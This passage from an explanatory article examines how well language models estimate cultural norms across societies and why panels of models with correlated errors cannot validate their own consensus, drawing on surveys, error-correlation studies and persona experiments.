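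The first column shows that the models predict well which behaviours people within a society consider more or less appropriate. But they are poor at predicting which societies are stricter about a particular behaviour, and their estimates for different societies are much too similar. Most of their success within each society must therefore come from norms that are similar nearly everywhere.

Eriksson and colleagues emphasise that the models' estimates show less than half of the real variation between societies. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because estimates that correlate at only .27 with the truth have the smallest squared errors when they are spread 27% as widely as the true values. By this standard, the models' estimates should have varied even less. The weak correlation is a more serious problem, because it means the estimates often differ between societies in the wrong direction.

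A rough calculation from the averages in the table shows that the models gained little from being told the country. The baseline is a forecaster who knows the worldwide average for each situation and gives it for every society. In estimating differences between societies, Gemini's squared errors would be about 9% smaller than the forecaster's, those of the two GPT models 2–3% smaller, and Claude's slightly larger. Errors in the survey averages make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Correcting for these errors and for randomness in the models' answers raises the correlations to between .26 and .40.

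A model with high competence on one community's key, such as a Dutch one, may only be giving answers that people in most countries share. Researchers should therefore also score the same answers against other countries' keys. If a model told to answer for the Netherlands matches the Turkish key equally well, its answers aren't evidence of specifically Dutch knowledge. Questions on which the two countries differ are the most useful for this check.

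In the last column of the table, Claude beat 82% of people on average, much more than the other models, even though its correlations are among the lowest. This was largely because of how it used the scale. All four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, but Claude was only .19 points too strict, compared with .64 for GPT-5.4. It also exaggerated the differences between situations the least. In a consensus model for ratings, strictness and exaggeration would count as shift bias and scale bias, not competence. Eriksson and colleagues caution against using these figures to rank the models, because the models' reasoning settings differed.

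The models were best at telling societies apart on kissing and flirting, and poor on ordinary behaviours such as talking or reading a newspaper. They were generally more accurate on behaviours that people object to as vulgar, perhaps because writers discuss such differences more openly. Prompting in the local language helped a little, but none of the models recovered the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic.

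When the prompt didn't name a society, the models seem to have defaulted to their own estimates of American ratings. Three of the four gave ratings closest to those they had given for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States came second after Australia. But these ratings weren't especially close to Americans' actual survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the societies surveyed, depending on the model.

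The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies. Most of that pattern disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for how unusual a society's norms are and how widely its ratings vary, so the norms of more developed societies may be easier to guess. A conference abstract by Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, reports a similar pattern for moral values in 48 nations. Models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped others, especially in the Middle East. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), apparently about the same research, reports that models overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations.

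The survey of 90 societies is an imperfect answer key because it used convenience samples, which were on average 70% students. However, students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and naming students in the prompt barely improved GPT-5's accuracy. A mismatch between the people surveyed and the people GPT-5 was asked about therefore probably doesn't explain the weak correlations.

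### When the rows are countries

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, uses ideas from consensus analysis for a different purpose. It covers eight models, nine domains and 170 countries. For each domain, the researchers ask a model the same question about every country, such as what its national dish is, and record the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. They then build a table of how similar the model's answers are across countries.

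Each row of that table is a country as one model describes it, not a respondent. A large first factor therefore means that the model gives similar answers for most countries. It doesn't show that people agree, and a country's loading doesn't measure anyone's competence.

The table's effective rank measures how many distinct patterns it contains, and its spectral gap ratio measures how much the countries have in common. The table would have a single eigenvalue above zero if a model gave identical answers for all 170 countries, and 170 equal eigenvalues if no two countries shared an answer. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, gives house numbers as an example close to the first case and currencies as one close to the second. Answers about religion follow a few patterns that divide the countries into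 separate blocks. Answers about food follow many patterns, but neighbouring countries share ingredients and dishes.

According to MBZUAI, all eight models treated food the way they treated currency, as if each country's cuisine were unique. Larger models didn't do much better. Llama's 8-billion-parameter version outscored its 70-billion-parameter one, and two sizes of Gemma scored about the same. GPT-2, a much older model, treated all countries as alike in every domain.

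The human data come from only 80 people in 16 world regions, who ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. The ranking therefore measures people's expectations, not how similar the countries are. It also places the domains on a single scale from common to country-specific, so it can't show whether cuisines form regional clusters. Participants put national dishes near the country-specific end, along with currency. The criticism that models miss the connections between cuisines may be right, but this ranking doesn't establish it.

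The study's second experiment tested something closer to practical skill. GPT-4o played users based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers, and six models recommended recipes to them in 1,200 conversations. An automated judge scored how well each recipe suited the user and how hard the model had tried to understand that user. The Llama models, which had scored well on the structural measure, asked better questions and gave more suitable recipes. Gemma did worse, although it had done well on older tests of facts. Seven of the volunteers rated some of the conversations without knowing which model had produced them, and their rankings were similar to the judge's. But the volunteers found the recipes repetitive and shallow.

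According to the abstract, the structural measure predicts a model's ability to serve users from unfamiliar cultures better than existing measures do. But with six models, the correlation has only six data points, however many conversations each model had. It would have to exceed about .81 to be statistically significant, and models from the same family aren't independent.

The experiment is still valuable because it tests whether a model can adapt to an unfamiliar culture, which a competence score doesn't measure. In *Meta-Cultural Competence*, Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue that no model can learn every culture in advance, since people belong to countless overlapping groups that keep changing. They want models to recognize when a culture is unfamiliar and learn about it quickly. In human conversation, this includes explaining one's own assumptions and asking what the other person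 means. A model could do this well or badly whatever its competence on a community's key. In the recipe conversations, one model, Aya-8B, improved only when the researchers prompted it to ask about the user's background.

### Models that remain untested

The newest models in any of these comparisons are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from early 2026. None of the studies includes the strongest models available in December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The studies that used actual consensus models tested older language models. The only closed model in Pothugunta and Lalor's study is GPT-4o, from 2024, and the study of 170 countries used only open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters.

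Pothugunta and Lalor have published their code and data. Other researchers could therefore repeat the analysis with current models, keep the signs of the loadings, and score each model against a key estimated only from people's answers. With 146 questions, six prompts and ten countries, each model would have to give 8,760 short answers.

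## Panels made up only of language models

Collecting people's answers is slow and expensive, so a developer with access to ten language models might fit a consensus model to the language models' answers alone. This would give an answer key and ten competence scores in an afternoon. Pothugunta and Lalor fitted a key to language models' answers alone for each country, but they also had survey answers from that country's people to compare it with. Without such answers, the key describes what the language models have in common, and nothing in the data connects it with a community.

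### Why agreement can't expose a shared error

Suppose language models have learned, from much the same text, a common set of answers to true-false questions about a community's manners, and 20% of these answers differ from the community's own. On each question, a model uses the common answer with probability .8 and otherwise guesses. Two models then have an expected corrected match of .8 × .8 = .64, so the program estimates every model's competence as .8.

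Measured against the community's answers, competence is much lower. A model gives the common answer 90% of the time. It therefore gives the community's answer to 90% of the questions on which the two sets agree, and to 10% of those on which they differ:

.8 × .9 + .2 × .1 = .74.

Corrected for guessing, that is a competence of .48.

If the common set had matched the community's exactly, the models would have had the same expected matches and the same estimated competence of .8, so no eigenvalue ratio or measure of fit can distinguish the two cases. Adding models or questions only makes the estimate of .8 more precise.

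The ranking of the models can be wrong as well. Suppose the panel also includes one model that has learned the community's own answers and knows them with probability .8. Since the two sets of answers correlate at .6, its expected corrected match with each of the others is .8 × .8 × .6 = .384. In a large panel, the program therefore estimates its competence at .384/.8 = .48 and that of every other model at .8. Their true competences on the community's answers are .8 for this model and .48 for the others.

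People share mistakes too, as the students did about Spartacus. But unlike a mistake that a whole town shares, a mistake about the town that only language models share isn't part of local belief.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the answers that two public leaderboards had collected on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option:

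| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models. According to the regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and two that are each one standard deviation more accurate do so about 74% of the time.

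The random baseline is probably too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people choose them more often too. The measure also doesn't work for true-false questions, where two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. For these, researchers mark each answer as right or wrong and correlate the errors. Under local independence, that correlation should be about zero.

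*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) comes closest to the problem a consensus model addresses, because it treats the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of .39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas less than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

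Hard questions cause some correlation among people's errors too. The correlation between human annotators' errors on the same sentences, calculated from Kohli's figures, was only about .08. This comparison favours the people somewhat, because their own answers determined what counted as correct. It also treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it would miss a habit that some of them shared.

Some evidence of shared errors on cultural subjects comes from *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026), which tested four models from four companies on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 questions, and about four fifths of these answers were a "yes" that should have been "no". A consensus program given only these four models' answers would put all 172 mistakes in its estimated answer key. However, 75 of the 172 questions asked whether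 a script is used for religion, and some of these apparent errors may be disagreements about how much religious use counts.

The four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested on 90 societies also had similar strengths and weaknesses. Each model distinguished societies much better on some behaviours than on others, and the ranking of behaviours was similar across models, with correlations of .79 to .90. Adding a second model is therefore least likely to help with the behaviours on which the first is weak.

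*Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic but less convincing figure. It compared what people in nine countries consider important in their culture with what three models mention when describing it, and found that the models' deviations from people's priorities correlated at about .97. But each deviation is the model's figure minus the same human figure. On average, 45% of the labels for people's answers were for architecture and physical spaces, while the models covered all 11 categories fairly evenly, so every model has the same large shortfall for architecture. By a rough calculation, the deviations would still correlate at about .85 if the models' own figures varied independently around an even split with a standard deviation of five percentage points.

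### The effective number of respondents

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated respondents provide. If n respondents' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance for one respondent. With independent errors it would be 1/n times. The panel is therefore worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent respondents. Ten models whose errors correlate at .5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred such models are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than 1/ρ, which is 2.

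Several groups have measured these correlations. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts of 568 events, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers models that answer questions about images.

| Panel | Source | Error correlation | Worth in independent respondents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
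| Nine models from seven developers | Kohli | .39 | 2.2 |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | .21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | .56 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | .77 | 1.2 |
| 17 vision-language models | *Hidden Clones* | .53 between families, .67 within | about 1.8 |

The last figure comes from applying the formula to the correlation between families. *Hidden Clones* reports 2.9, using a different measure based on eigenvalues. The forecasting correlation is high partly because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but according to the paper, the correlation between human forecasters is typically only .1 to .3.

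The high correlation among the three newest models may partly reflect mistakes in the reference answers. Each of these models was right about 92% of the time. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong and the models otherwise made independent errors, all three would often be marked wrong on the same questions, and their errors would correlate at about .48. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but they report this check for the open-weight models, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

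A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. In a comparison on 400 pairs of replies, the three newest models had an effective number of only 1.4, but their majority vote was right 93% of the time. Five open-weight models had an effective number of 2.8, and their majority vote was right 71% of the time. But treating a panel's votes as independent can lead to overconfidence. In Kohli's study, the nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs of sentences and wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Hossain and colleagues found that counting every vote as independent can also make one system seem significantly better than another. In up to 28% of their comparisons, the difference was no longer significant when they counted each question only once.

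Choosing models from different developers helps less than we might expect. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different developers, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9. Mixing strong and weak models raises the effective number more. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight models to six leading ones, it rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three newest models alone.

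All these calculations require an answer key, because researchers can't correlate errors without knowing which answers are wrong. The correlation between raw answers also includes the models' agreement on correct answers. A developer with a model-only panel therefore can't calculate from the answers alone how many independent respondents the panel is equivalent to.

### Four personas and a test they always pass

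In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) applied the eigenvalue test to panels that each consisted of a single model. They wanted to bring a model's moral choices closer to those of people in a particular country. For each of 20 countries, they wrote four personas based on the World Values Survey: a young person, a middle-aged person, an older person, and one representing the whole country. Each persona answered 310 dilemmas about whom a car should spare in a crash.

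To check that the four personas weren't unrelated caricatures, Dao-Sy and colleagues treated them as informants in a consensus analysis. They did this with two sizes of the model Qwen2.5:

| | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median eigenvalue ratio | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| Countries with a ratio above 3 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Average agreement between two personas | 95.2% | 94.0% |
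| Dilemmas on which the personas weren't unanimous | 8.9% | 10.9% |

Such high ratios follow almost entirely from the agreement rate. An agreement rate of .952 on a two-way choice gives a corrected match of .904. If all six pairs of personas agreed equally often, the table of corrected matches, with 1s on its diagonal, would have a first eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × .904 = 3.71 and three others of 1 − .904 = .096, a ratio of about 39. The real ratios are lower, presumably because some pairs agree more than others.

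Four personas reach the required ratio of 3 if each pair agrees on just two thirds of the dilemmas. Any four prompts that leave most of a model's answers unchanged will therefore pass. The test rules out unrelated caricatures, as Dao-Sy and colleagues intended, but the agreement rate had already ruled them out.

Passing isn't evidence that the personas resemble a country's people. Dao-Sy and colleagues found that the answers their method produced for each country were no closer to that country's real preferences than to those of another country chosen at random. When they gave the method the wrong country's survey profile, the average distance from people's preferences rose only from .356 to .357 on the smaller model and from .395 to .412 on the larger one.

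The shared errors are easy to find once human answers are available. In all 20 countries, the smaller model's final answers favoured saving the larger group less often than people there did, by an average of 16 percentage points. Disagreement between the personas didn't show where such errors were. Across countries and types of dilemma, it correlated with the distance between the unadjusted model's preferences and people's at .06 for the smaller model and .02 for the larger one.

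Dao-Sy and colleagues also tried weighting the personas by their estimated reliability, much as a consensus model would. The weights often collapsed onto one persona because several gave nearly identical answers. Their main method brought six of seven models 10–24% closer to people's preferences. This result supports using the personas to steer a model, but human data were needed to establish it.

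### Ranking models without labels

In *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024) rank models without an answer key. They take three models at a time and have each one judge the other two, which usually identifies the worst of the three. They compare this to how an expert and a fairly knowledgeable person can both spot a novice. Repeating the procedure over many triplets gives a ranking, which came close to the true one for summaries, multiple-choice questions and dialogue.

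In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) have judge models compare pairs of replies. Their method estimates the quality of each competing model and the reliability of each judge together, with reliability playing the role of competence in a consensus model. This brought the rankings closer to human preferences than weighting all judges equally. Xu and colleagues warn that when a method's assumptions are wrong, more data can increase confidence in a wrong ranking. Their method seems open to the same problem if all the judges share a bias, such as favoring long replies.

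Kim and colleagues show how shared errors distort such rankings. They scored models using another accurate model's answers as the key. Whichever model supplied the key, less accurate models scored too high, because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct, and more accurate models scored too low. This is the same distortion as in the example where the best model came last.

Some methods account for dependence between models. Kohli describes CARE, a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues that models the correlations between judges and reduces aggregation errors by up to 25%. Kohli also tried to choose weights that minimise correlated error, but the results were unstable. The weights recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to dependence on one dataset but did worse than a majority vote on another, even though they were set using correct answers. The Dawid-Skene model, which uses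 no correct answers, scored 70.7% on one dataset, where a majority vote scored 72.0%, and 89.5% on another, where a majority vote scored 88.7%.

Modelling dependence can help when only some models share an error, because their answers differ from those of the other models. If every model gives the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement from which to detect the error.

One kind of shared error can be detected without an answer key. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) present models with a statement and its opposite on separate occasions. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is more than 72, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. The rate of these contradictions is therefore a guaranteed minimum for the rate of shared errors. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and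 colleagues found that the contradictions accounted for between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted.

In the remaining errors, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. Those answers are consistent with each other, so they look exactly like knowledge. Models may often make this kind of mistake about customs. A model that has learned the wrong country's rule about refusing food will probably say that refusing is polite and deny that it is rude.

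### What a few human answers add

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared 1,238 pairs of ratings, in which a human annotator and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the same answers about the culture of the Igbo, a people of Nigeria. Their agreement on the accuracy and richness of the cultural content was below .115, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model was systematically too lenient, though part of the difference may be due to the strictness of the only annotator. A panel of similar models could have agreed on the lenient ratings without anyone noticing.

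Asking people even a small sample of the questions can correct a panel's average score. Suppose the developer in the earlier example picks 100 questions at random, asks enough people to establish the community's answer to each, and finds that the models' common answers are wrong on 20. The 95% interval for the share of wrong answers is about 12–28%, which puts the models' competence between roughly .35 and .6 instead of at .8. The developer still doesn't know which of the models' common answers to the remaining questions are wrong.

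This sample takes 900 answers at nine people per question, and the developer could use those answers to score each model directly. The developer could also add the models' judgements on further questions, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of correct answers needed by more than half.

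Human answers can also guide the choice of voting method. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight factuality datasets to choose between a plain majority vote and several alternatives, some of which discount correlated votes. They ended up with the plain majority every time, so they see the procedure as a safeguard against using an unsuitable method in a new setting.

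Findings from one subject's labels may not apply to another subject. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to identify shared errors among the claims that two models accepted. Given one shared error and one correct claim, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% on new datasets. A detector trained on Dutch etiquette might be of little use for Turkish etiquette.

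### Where a model-only panel is useful

A majority vote of models can substitute well for human labels on tasks where people have already checked that it works. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) reports that the majority vote of eleven models came close to human labels on standard datasets such as news articles and film reviews, though the best single model sometimes did better than the vote. These datasets are favourable cases because their categories are familiar and people mostly agree about them.

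A panel can also establish whether a verdict is reproducible. In *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026), Lago, Castellana and Nemše calculate how often a small panel would reach the same verdict as the larger population of evaluators it was drawn from. This is useful for an automated system that has to give the same verdict whichever models are on the panel. They stress that a reproducible verdict isn't necessarily true.

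In a study of a community's norms, the most practical use of a panel of language models is to decide which questions to ask people first. When models disagree about a question with one shared answer, at least one of them must be wrong. In Kohli's study, the majority vote was right on 63% of the items on which the nine models disagreed, compared with 91% of those on which they were unanimous. Disagreements between different models are probably a better guide than disagreements between personas of one model, which didn't locate errors in the crash dilemmas.

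The researcher should also ask people about a random sample of the questions on which the models are unanimous, since only those questions can contain errors that all the models share. If 9% of the unanimous answers were wrong, as in Kohli's study, a sample of 32 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer.
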